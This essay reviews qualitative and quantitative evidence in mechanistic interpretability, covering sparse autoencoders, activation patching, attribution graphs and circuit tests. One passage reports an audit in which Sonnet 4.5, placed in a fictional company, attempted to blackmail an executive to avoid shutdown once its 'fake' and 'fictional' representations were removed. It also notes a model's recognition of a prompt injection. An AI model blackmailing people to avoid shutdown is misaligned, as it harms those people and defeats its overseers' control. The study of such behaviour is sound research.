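# Qualitative and quantitative evidence in the mechanistic interpretability of language models

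## What a mechanistic explanation claims and what can count as evidence for it

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of artificial intelligence research, try to explain what a neural network does by describing the computation inside it. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the aim as reverse engineering a trained network's numbers, called weights, into an algorithm that a person can follow, perhaps one as explicit as pseudocode. This work is necessary because nobody designs that algorithm. Engineers choose the network's structure and training procedure, and training then adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the network's predictions improve.

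Researchers know every weight in a language model, can repeat any experiment exactly, and can change any number inside the network at any moment, yet they usually cannot say why it gives one answer rather than another (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*). So they study it with hypotheses and experiments, roughly as a biologist studies a cell. Much of their evidence comes from looking at examples, diagrams or a single striking experiment and judging that a pattern is real. Other evidence comes as a score, which may measure how good an explanation is or only something easier to obtain. Working out which of these a score measures takes some knowledge of how the networks work and of exactly what the explanation claims.

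### Inside a transformer

Most current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer calculates something from it and adds the result back on, so that the vector accumulates the output of every layer so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

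$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention output has gone in. An activation is any number, or vector of numbers, that the network computes on a particular input. Weights stay the same from one input to the next.

Each layer adds an attention term and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term to the stream. The attention term comes from several attention heads working in parallel, which move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the stream. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. The entries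 of the longer vector are the MLP's neurons. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that remains a standard test subject, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. Because each component's output can reach every later component, *MechRL* (2026) counts roughly 32,000 connections between them.

At the top of the stack the model turns the final vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The logit of a token $a$ is the dot product of the final vector $h_L$ with an output vector $u_a$ that belongs to that token. Because $h_L$ is a sum, the gap between two logits is a sum as well:

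$$(u_a - u_b)\cdot h_L = \sum_c (u_a - u_b)\cdot c$$

Here $c$ runs over the token's initial vector and everything that the heads and MLPs have added. (The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that researchers often treat as a fixed factor.) This gap is the logit difference, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one. For example, *For What Reason?* (2026), a study of how models encode causation and antithesis, uses the logits of "able" and "unable".

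Logits can show effects that are hard to see in probabilities, though probabilities are easier to read. Suppose that a component adds 2 to the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. If the two answers were equally likely, the probability of the right one rises from 50% to 88%. If the logit difference was already 4, the same contribution raises the probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%, and the component seems to do little. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) adds that probability can fail to reveal components that suppress the correct answer. The logit difference also has a limitation, because it covers only two tokens and may hardly change if an experiment makes some third word the most likely output. Measures that compare the whole output distribution, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, do detect such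 a shift.

### Features, circuits and interventions

A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that a model is thought to represent internally, often as a direction in its activations. For example, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a chat model towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues warn that such a direction may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal.

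Many single neurons respond to unrelated things, which makes them hard to use as units of explanation. Bereska and Gavves describe a neuron that is active for pictures of both cats and cars. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. Researchers built the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network, to separate these features. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions out of many. In the notation of *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), an SAE maps an activation $x$ to a vector $z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$ with at least as many entries as $x$, then rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping most entries of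 $z$ at zero. Each entry of $z$ is called a latent. For example, an SAE might rewrite the activation on the word "Paris" as one latent for capital cities plus another for France. Training doesn't check whether the model itself uses these pieces, so a latent may or may not match a feature.

A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. The best-known example consists of two attention heads in different layers that continue a repeated sequence. If "Dursley" has followed "Mr" once, they raise the score of "Dursley" after the next "Mr".

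To find out what depends on a component, researchers interfere with it. Ablation replaces its activation with zero, with an average or with a value from another input; one might zero a head's output on a thousand prompts and count how many the model still completes correctly. Zero is a crude choice, because it can put the network into a state that no real input produces, and *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, advises caution in reading the results. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. A researcher might take a sentence that calls for "able" and one that calls for "unable", copy a single layer's activation at a single position from the second run into the first, and measure how far the logit difference moves. A common way to scale the result is

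$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{base}}}{LD_{\text{source}} - LD_{\text{base}}}$$

which is 0 if the copied activation changes nothing and 1 if it carries the whole difference between the two sentences.

The result of a patching experiment can depend on the direction of copying. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions. Noising puts an activation from a corrupted input into a clean run, which tests whether the original activation was necessary. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run, which tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. If two heads supply the same information and either is enough, noising one of them has no effect, so neither appears to matter, whereas denoising either one restores the answer. If the model needs both heads, noising either one disrupts the answer, but denoising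 only one does not restore it. An experimenter who tries only one direction can therefore miss a component that the other would have revealed.

### Where, what and how

A mechanistic explanation can make claims about where the model computes a behaviour, what a component represents, or which algorithm the model runs. Papers often move from one kind of claim to another, although each kind needs different evidence.

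Claims about where a model does something rest mostly on ablation and patching. Barez and colleagues give the example "This MLP retrieves factual knowledge about Paris". The experiment behind such a claim may well have found a real causal pathway, but it doesn't show how many other pathways contribute to the same answer. It also doesn't show what the MLP does with its input, because a component can be necessary for an answer without storing the knowledge behind it.

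For claims about representation, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Suppose a researcher claims that certain activations represent whether the subject of a sentence is plural. First, the activations must carry this information, so that a simple classifier can recover it from them. Second, the model must use the information, so that removing it makes verb agreement worse. Third, the activations must be able to misrepresent the subject. If the researcher patches the plural signal into a sentence about one key, the model should become more likely to continue with "are". The third test excludes patterns that merely accompany plural subjects without standing for plurality in the model's computation, because the researcher could not use them to produce that mistake.

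Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the goal of a computation, the algorithm and representations that achieve the goal, and the physical implementation. A neural network's implementation consists of matrix multiplications with known weights, and in a simple task the goal may be obvious too. The algorithm and representations are still unknown. Two programs can both add two-digit numbers but use different algorithms, with one working column by column with a carry and the other looking up the sum in a stored table.

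### The same outputs or the same steps

Those two programs give identical answers on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. An explanation of the table program as column addition would therefore pass every test that compares answers, but it would be wrong about how the program works, because it predicts a carry and the program has none. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. They call it explanatorily faithful, over some set of data, to the extent that the intermediate states it predicts at each layer closely match the model's activations there.

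Researchers mostly want explanatory faithfulness, but behavioural faithfulness is far easier to measure because it requires only outputs. Measuring explanatory faithfulness requires comparing intermediate states, so researchers have to translate between an explanation in words or pseudocode and a vector of activations, and decide how closely the two must match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this choice depends on the interpreter's purpose, and that any interpretation is relative to a given precision and a given metric of precision. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), which also distinguishes explanatory from behavioural faithfulness, points out that researchers must first divide the model into meaningful parts, and that the parts that do the computing may not match the architecture's heads and layers.

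In circuit research, there is reason to doubt that agreement in outputs is a good sign of agreement in steps. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes how a circuit can compute a very different function from the full model's but happen to match it on the one input tested. Testing more inputs makes that coincidence less likely, but it doesn't remove a difficulty raised in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026). A circuit test replaces the signals from the rest of the network, and a circuit can score well because it suits the replacements.

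### Numbers and causes

Evidence for a mechanistic explanation can be qualitative or quantitative, and either kind can be observational or causal. Qualitative evidence rests on someone's judgement of what they see, while quantitative evidence is expressed as a number. Observational evidence comes from watching the network run, and causal evidence comes from changing something inside it. Quantitative evidence is not necessarily stronger than qualitative evidence, and because all four combinations occur, it is not necessarily causal either.

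| | Observational | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| **Qualitative** | Reading the passages on which an SAE latent is most active | Steering the model once and reading the altered reply |
| **Quantitative** | The accuracy of a probe | The average effect of patching a component over many prompts |

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to illustrate what a probe can establish. If a probe predicts from one layer whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer does not necessarily compute it. An earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the reply. A more accurate probe or a larger test set would not rule out this possibility. The paper also cites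 work in which a probe had high accuracy but steering along its direction did not reliably change behaviour.

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it generates text. If a researcher adds a supposed refusal direction and the model then declines to give a pancake recipe, that is causal evidence, even without statistics, that this change affected this reply. Probe accuracy, however high, cannot show that. The example does not show how often the change would have this effect, or whether a random direction of the same size would have done the same.

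Averaging over many prompts addresses how often an effect occurs, but it can hide differences between prompts. If patching raises the logit difference by 3 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the mean effect is an increase of 1, which occurs on none of them. Joshi and colleagues argue that even a consistent effect supports only the claim that intervening at this place changes refusal under the tested conditions. They draw on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals about a single case, and they argue that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable. That seems too pessimistic about any one counterfactual, since a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed. But their point holds for the interventions that nobody has run, which are nearly all of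 the possible ones.

### What to ask of a metric

The social sciences can help a great deal with quantitative evidence, because social scientists have long had to measure things that can't be observed directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows their term for such a thing, "construct", and their practice of distinguishing a construct from its measurements. The quality of an explanation is a construct in this sense, and any score for it is a proxy metric.

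Suppose someone wants to track their body fat using only a bathroom scale. If they step on it three times in a row and get the same reading each time, the scale is reliable. A measure is valid if it tracks the property of interest, and the scale is not a very valid measure of body fat because weight also includes muscle. If they want to know whether this month differs from last month, the scale must also be able to discriminate between the two. A scale that rounds to the nearest five kilograms can give steady readings but is too coarse to do this.

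Noise limits how small a difference a metric can reliably detect. Chanin estimates a metric's noise from five repeated runs and calculates that two single measurements must differ by about 3.9 standard deviations before the difference is trustworthy at the usual 95% level. If a bathroom scale's readings have a standard deviation of half a kilogram, a change of less than two kilograms could be noise. In interpretability, the noise may come from the random seed of the evaluation, even when the model and the explanation stay the same.

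Validity is by far the hardest of the three to check, and a repeatable score can still be invalid. Chanin notes that an arbitrary but repeatable function of an SAE's latents could pass tests of noise and discrimination. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) sets out a strict standard from psychology, under which a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the system and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. The first condition matters here because if a model has no single internal feature for honesty, no score can measure how well a latent recovers it. The second is more practical because it suggests an experiment in which researchers deliberately make an explanation worse and check whether its score falls.

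That requires knowing which explanation is worse, but the true features of a real language model are unknown. Chanin therefore tests several metrics for SAEs on artificial activations, each the sum of a few directions from a known list, so that there is a right answer to compare with. This setup assumes that activations are sparse sums of directions, as SAEs themselves do. Failure in such a favourable setting counts heavily against a metric, but the relevance of success to real models depends on how well they fit the same description.

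## Evidence from inspection: how it works, the case for it and how it has misled

Since nobody has a list of a language model's true features, most explanations start with someone looking at examples. A researcher who has just trained an SAE with a hundred thousand latents doesn't know what any of them responds to. To find out, they usually read a page of text snippets.

### Where selection enters

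To interpret one latent, a researcher runs the model over a large body of text, records how active the latent is on each token, and sorts the passages by that number. They read the top twenty or so, with the words that most activate the latent highlighted, and look for something the passages have in common. If the highlighted words are "keys", "dogs" and "senators", and each is the subject of its sentence, they might label the latent "plural subjects".

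Those twenty passages are not a representative sample. If the latent is active on one token in a thousand, it is active a million times in a billion tokens of text. The researcher has then read about 0.002% of its activity, all from where it is strongest, and the latent may respond to something else at moderate strength. The choice of text also matters. A latent for French will look like a latent for legal French if the only French in the collection comes from court reports. Researchers then choose which latents to publish, often those with the clearest labels.

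*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, takes some precautions against this. It shows passages at a range of activation strengths, from the latent's maximum down to zero, and includes fifty randomly chosen latents from each model. The labels can still be too broad. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, completes with the word "during", but found no latent that was active on all twelve. A latent whose examples suggest the label "say 'during'" must therefore stand for something narrower.

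Experiments that change the model's behaviour can also leave a wrong label uncorrected. Anthropic kept a latent it had labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" switched on, and Claude mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. In *The Utility of Interpretability*, a Latent Space interview, Ameisen said the team later realised that the latent was closer to representing awe at the bridge's beauty. Both labels predict that the model will talk about the bridge, so the experiment could not distinguish them.

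Attention patterns require less guesswork, because they are numbers that the model uses directly. Researchers draw a head's attention weights as a grid or as lines between words. Someone might first notice the circuit that continues repeated sequences by seeing a line from the second "Mr" back to "Dursley". But the pattern doesn't show what the head copies or whether the answer depends on it. A head can put nearly all its weight on one word and then add a vector that barely changes any logit. With so many heads to look through, some patterns will also look meaningful by chance. If each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads attended to one of ten earlier words at random, one or two of them on average would attend to the subject of the sentence twice in a row.

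### Reading an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of which latents influenced which others, and through them the output, on a single prompt. To draw one, Ameisen and colleagues first train a cross-layer transcoder. It works like an SAE, but instead of rewriting an activation it predicts what the model's MLPs will output from what goes into them. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

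$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the latents at layer $\ell'$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell$. The researchers can then run the model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs. When they did this to an 18-layer research model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's in about half the cases on a test that left out the easiest tokens.

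That is too inaccurate for studying a particular prompt. So for each prompt they add the transcoder's errors back in as extra terms, and freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation at the values they had in the original model. The outputs now match exactly, but the match is no evidence for the explanation, because the correction guarantees it. What the researchers gain is that the latents now influence each other linearly. The influence of latent $s$ on latent $t$ is

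$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

the activation of $s$ times a weight that is fixed for this prompt, and the influences on $t$ add up to its total input.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. A pruning algorithm removes the weak ones, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and people do most of the remaining work by eye.

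The 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The researchers label the latents in the graph by reading their top examples and the tokens they promote, then merge latents into groups called supernodes. For example, three latents respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but the researchers treat them as one because only the initial D matters here. In the finished diagram, boxes for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to boxes for saying D, A and G, which lead to a box for "say DAG".

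Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping of latents, but found no method that could produce all the groups they needed to illustrate their claims. So the claim partly determines the groups, and this can hide what the latents in them respond to. In the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one latent in the group for Jordan is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. They include it because it plays a part on this prompt. That may well be right, but a reader who sees only a box labelled with Jordan's name would not guess that the group contains such a latent.

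### What the scores measure

The main scores for a graph depend on how much of the influence on the output comes from tokens and latents, and how much comes from the error terms, which nobody can interpret. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute size of each influence and scale those entering each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of these scaled influences, summing over paths of every length gives the total influence of each node on every other:

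$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens through paths that run entirely through latents. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error term, and the latent gets 75% of its input from a token and 25% from another error term. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The completeness score is higher because it gives partial credit, counting the output's 80% and the latent's 75% separately.

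On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. Ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer, had scores of 0.37 and 0.78. The gap between the two methods is large on replacement and small on completeness, so the choice to report only one score affects how different they appear.

Neither score involves the labels, so shuffling them at random, with "say DAG" becoming "basketball", would leave both scores unchanged. The scores measure how much of the computation the latents cover, which is useful, but an explanation also has to state what the latents do. Ameisen and colleagues rely heavily on subjective judgement for this, and they leave readers to decide whether the groups make sense. They also chose not to measure whether their simplified diagrams are sufficient to produce the output, because the diagrams deliberately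 omit uninteresting but necessary parts, such as latents for "this is a math problem". The scores therefore apply to a much larger graph than the one most readers will look at.

A graph can even improve on one measure while becoming less accurate. Shorter paths from the prompt to the output are easier to understand, and the cross-layer method reduces the average length from 3.7 steps to 2.3. On a prompt about capitals and countries, the layer-by-layer method gives a chain in which latents for Copenhagen and Denmark keep reinforcing each other. The cross-layer method collapses the chain, so its graph no longer shows this repeated reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does work this way, the shorter graph misrepresents it.

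Their better evidence comes from interventions, in which they change a group of latents inside the original model and check whether other latents and the output respond as the graph predicts. When they reversed the latents for "ends in 6" in the sum 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. It looks as if the model added 9 to itself and kept the tens digit. By the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" should have made the model add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91. They advise being skeptical of such numerical explanations.

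Across many pairs of latents, the first latent's influence on the second in the graph has a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. This is evidence that the graphs provide good guesses about which latents affect which. The evidence for the graph as a whole is weaker. When the researchers make the same change in the original model and in its replacement, the effects one layer later point in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grow considerably over further layers. The case studies also involve selection, because the researchers typically try the change over several ranges of layers and use the range with the largest effect.

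Some graphs omit the interesting step. If a multiple-choice question asks when World War II ended and the model answers "B", the graph traces the answer to a latent that marks the correct option, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The model does this through attention, which the method freezes. Anthropic's researchers estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and the case studies they publish come from these successes. They judge by eye whether an insight is satisfying, since there is no formula for it. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues have since worked with Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations to replicate and extend the method. Replication makes it less likely that the graphs depend on one team's software, though two teams can produce the same graph and still disagree about what to call its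 parts.

### Examples and counts in a single paper

A more recent Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), lets us compare vivid examples with the rates behind them. It draws on global workspace theory from neuroscience, which holds that the brain has many specialised processes working separately, and that a person becomes aware of something when it enters a small shared space that all of them can read. The study claims that some of a language model's representations play a similar role.

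To find these representations, the researchers ask which words an activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate how a small change to the residual stream there would affect the final layer, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

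Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then by the model's output vectors gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers read the highest-scoring tokens. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", these tokens include "spider" at the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The researchers test such readings with a swap. Each word has its own direction in the activations, so they can exchange an activation's strength along the "spider" direction with its strength along the "ant" direction and leave everything else unchanged. For most of its claims about how models work, the paper gives one such example and then a count.

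| Claim | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unspoken steps of reasoning pass through these representations | Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6 | The swap works on 54% of two-step questions in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 |
| Many operations can use the same representation | Swapping "France" for "China" changes the capital, the language and the continent | 76 of 192 swaps work, or 101 at double strength |
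| The model names what they contain | Swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" changes the sport it was thinking of | The new item enters the top five answers in 88% of trials |

The France example works on all three questions, whereas swaps in general work about 40% of the time. They work most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. The example is genuine, but a reader who saw only that example would think the effect was much more reliable than it is.

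The counts also come with controls that a single example could not provide. The direction for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would not be evidence of an intermediate step. But swapping the intermediate word takes effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, so the model seems to use the idea of a spider before it works out the number of legs. The researchers also built representations of the intermediate ideas by a separate method and split each into a part that their word directions account for and a remainder. The first part held only 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. This is good evidence that the word directions matter more than their share of the variance would suggest.

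The paper relies more on reading when it audits models for dangerous behaviour. In one case, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results about Anthropic and didn't mention them in its reply. The list of words at that point included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", and Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model recognised an attempt to manipulate it and therefore ignored the results. That is plausible, but the list is evidence of what the model represented and doesn't show that this caused it to ignore the results.

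In another case they did intervene. They placed Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive, and noticed "fake" and "fictional" among the words. When they removed the directions for 28 such words, blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. This is far stronger evidence than an annotated transcript. But the comparison is with removing nothing, so on its own it doesn't show whether removing any other 28 directions would have had the same effect.

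Whether all of this amounts to a "workspace" is a further question of interpretation. The researchers note that they found no clearly separate specialised processes of the sort the theory describes, and that the sharing happens in one pass through the layers rather than through loops as in the brain. Two of the neuroscientists behind the theory, Dehaene and Naccache, report in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that they questioned Anthropic's Jack Lindsey over several rounds while the paper was still changing, partly in response to their queries. Unlike readers of a finished set of examples, they therefore had some influence on the evidence before it was final.

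### The case for looking

The fullest defence of inspection is *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a short 2024 note by Olah and Jermyn, who also worked on attribution graphs. They argue that interpretability should treat qualitative results as first-class evidence because the field is young and young sciences need such results.

The case for inspection begins with the lack of a settled paradigm. Most scientists train in mature fields with standard measurements that everyone understands, but those measurements came late. Biologists had to discover cells before anyone could count white blood cells in a cancer patient. Interpretability researchers still disagree about whether it makes sense to describe a model in terms of features at all, so it isn't clear what they should count.

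Interpretability researchers also don't know which hypotheses to test. A number can help them choose between explanations they already have, but it rarely suggests a new one. A physicist comparing general relativity with one particular rival can look for a quantity on which the two theories disagree, and a single number may be enough to decide between them. But a physicist in the 1800s could not have found out why the sun shines by comparing the available theories, because nobody had thought of nuclear physics. Olah and Jermyn think that interpretability is closer to the second situation.

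Summary statistics can also hide important differences between datasets. Olah and Jermyn give the example of Anscombe's quartet, four small sets of points with the same means, standard deviations and correlation. Plotting them shows that one is a loose cloud around a line, one is a smooth curve, and the other two each owe their correlation or slope to a single stray point.

Their sharpest criticism is of papers that define a metric, claim that it corresponds to some property, and then measure it carefully. Error bars make the plots look rigorous, but they only indicate how reliable the measurements are, and the weak point is whether the metric is valid. They include their own team in this criticism. In its study of tanh regularisation, a way of training sparse dictionaries such as SAEs, the summary statistics looked promising until the researchers inspected the features and found that the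 statistics were misleading.

Olah and Jermyn suggest that researchers keep relying on summary statistics despite this problem partly because of their tools. A standard line plot needs only one number for each point, while showing thousands of examples requires custom software. Summary statistics are also easier to defend, because results in a familiar format at least look scientific.

I find the criticism of metrics hard to dispute, but it doesn't follow that looking is safer.

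Anscombe's points have only two coordinates, so a plot can show everything about them. An activation in a language model has thousands of coordinates, and a page of twenty passages only summarizes it, as an average does. The page gives more detail than the average, but someone still had to choose which passages to include.

### The signal of structure

Olah and Jermyn accept that researchers can very easily fool themselves with qualitative work. They propose trusting a result if it has what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so detailed that it cannot be noise or an artefact of the measurement and must have come from the object under study. The observer doesn't have to understand the pattern or have predicted it.

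Robert Hooke's 1665 drawings of cells didn't need a significance test, because a flaw in the lens might produce a blur or a halo but not row upon row of small walled chambers. Even if Hooke had first looked at hundreds of dull specimens and not reported them, the cells would still be there. This kind of evidence therefore partly answers worries about selection. A researcher who tries a hundred comparisons and reports the one with a 1-in-100 result has found nothing, but chance would not produce the pattern Hooke drew in any realistic number of specimens.

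Olah and Jermyn take their neural network examples from image models. DeepDream, a program from 2015, alters a picture to make parts of an image network more active, which fills the picture with elaborate eyes and animals. The weights between neurons that detect curves form an intricate, regular pattern. They argue that the structure in both cases must come from the network, whatever that structure means.

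The hard part is showing that nothing else could have produced the pattern. Every experiment on a language model involves a text as well as a model, and texts have a lot of structure of their own. A latent's top-activating passages may look strikingly coherent because the latent responds to one thing, or because the collection contains many similar passages.

### How inspection has misled

Olah and Jermyn themselves use saliency maps as a warning. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision, and a good one clearly traces the outline of a bird, for example. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several methods for drawing these maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should change greatly when the learned weights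 are replaced. Some methods passed this test, including the plain gradient. But for others, such as guided backpropagation, the maps hardly changed even after the upper layers had become random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. The bird's outline in such a map is real structure, but it comes from the photograph rather than from what the network has learned. Random baselines of this kind have since become important for testing SAEs as well.

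In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found a similar problem with text. They studied neurons in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For each neuron, they collected the ten sentences that activated it most strongly in each of four collections of text, including Wikipedia and a set of books. Within one collection, the ten sentences often had an obvious theme, but the same neuron's top sentences in another collection often had a different theme or none that anyone could see. The researchers attributed this partly to each collection covering only a narrow range of possible English sentences. A careful reader with only one collection would have confidently mislabeled the neuron, and reading more of that collection would not have exposed the mistake.

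Feature visualisations, which are closely related to DeepDream, are synthetic images that researchers optimise to activate one unit of a network as strongly as possible. They became famous partly because they were so striking, but in 2020 Judy Borowski and colleagues found that ordinary photographs were better at helping people predict a unit's response. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right about 82% of the time with synthetic images, well above the 50% expected from guessing, and about 92% of the time with ordinary photographs.

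The feature visualisations pass Olah and Jermyn's test more easily than the photographs do, because their structure can only come from the network and the optimisation. The photographs were still a better guide to what the units respond to, so the signal of structure evidently doesn't measure how much an observer will understand.

### Judging by intuition

Critics of the field think these cases reflect a general habit. In 2022, Tilman Räuker, Stephen Casper and colleagues surveyed more than 300 works on the inner workings of neural networks and found that cherry-picking was common. They objected that researchers who evaluate explanations by intuition treat hypotheses as conclusions. If a visualisation of a neuron looks like a dog, it is reasonable to hypothesise that the neuron detects dogs. The hypothesis looks better if the neuron is also active on photographs of dogs, but the neuron might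 be responding to fur or to grass. The critics want researchers to use the interpretation, for example by correctly predicting which images the network will get wrong once the neuron is removed.

They also worry that judging methods by their best examples will lead researchers to develop methods that produce a few excellent examples, while finding a dangerous flaw in a model requires a method that works on average or in the worst case. They add that requiring an explanation to feel right to a person will always favor simple mechanisms over complicated ones, even though people use neural networks for problems too complicated to program by hand.

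A related complaint is that interpretability has no public benchmark for testing whether someone has understood a network. Researchers who build more capable models can be fairly careless about theory, because a bad idea will show up as a poor benchmark result. Without such a check, mistakes in interpretability can go unnoticed for years. In a well-known warning from 2017, the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of their field to a simulated microprocessor running old video games. When they removed transistors one at a time, they found some that only *Donkey Kong* needed. But no transistor in the chip is dedicated to a particular game, and their results came nowhere near explaining how the chip works.

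Jonas and Kording's study raises doubts about causal experiments as well as inspection, since they removed transistors and could count the results exactly. The mistake would lie in the interpretation, which is also where Olah and Jermyn see the danger of metrics. Neither they nor the critics of inspection think that interpretability has a metric that researchers can trust. Olah and Jermyn conclude that researchers should look more closely at the data, while the critics conclude that researchers should use their explanations for something practical, such as finding a flaw that someone has planted in a model.

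The signal of structure answers part of the criticism. If a pattern is detailed enough, it exists no matter how many others the researcher rejected, though the charge of cherry-picking still applies to claims about how often it occurs, as the quarter of prompts and the 76 swaps out of 192 illustrate. The signal also doesn't establish what the pattern means. Hooke was right that cork contains small chambers, but biologists took nearly two centuries to recognise cells as the units of all living things. Few observations in language models are nearly as striking as Hooke's. Twenty passages with plural subjects are a reason to form a hypothesis, and a researcher who has read a thousand such pages should expect some of them to mislead.

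Addition is a rare case in which researchers could check their interpretations of latents against every case. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so Ameisen and colleagues ran them all and plotted each latent's activity on a grid, with one number along each side. The grids showed that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling the same latents from text examples. For instance, they had labelled one latent "the sum ends in 5" because a number ending in 5 came next in the examples, but the latent was for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". A latent for sums ending in 5 would also be active on the grid for 7 + 8 and 2 + 3. They corrected the mistake by inspection too, but of the whole domain instead of a sample. Researchers can't draw such a grid for the ways in which a model might refuse a request, and Ameisen and colleagues expect that the labels there are considerably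 worse.

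## Measuring a circuit by removing the rest of the network

When there are too many possible inputs to check one by one, researchers can test a proposed circuit by switching off the rest of the network and seeing whether the model still does the task. The best-known score from such a test is for a circuit in GPT-2 small.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so they call the task indirect object identification (IOI). They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The mean difference between the two logits was 3.56.

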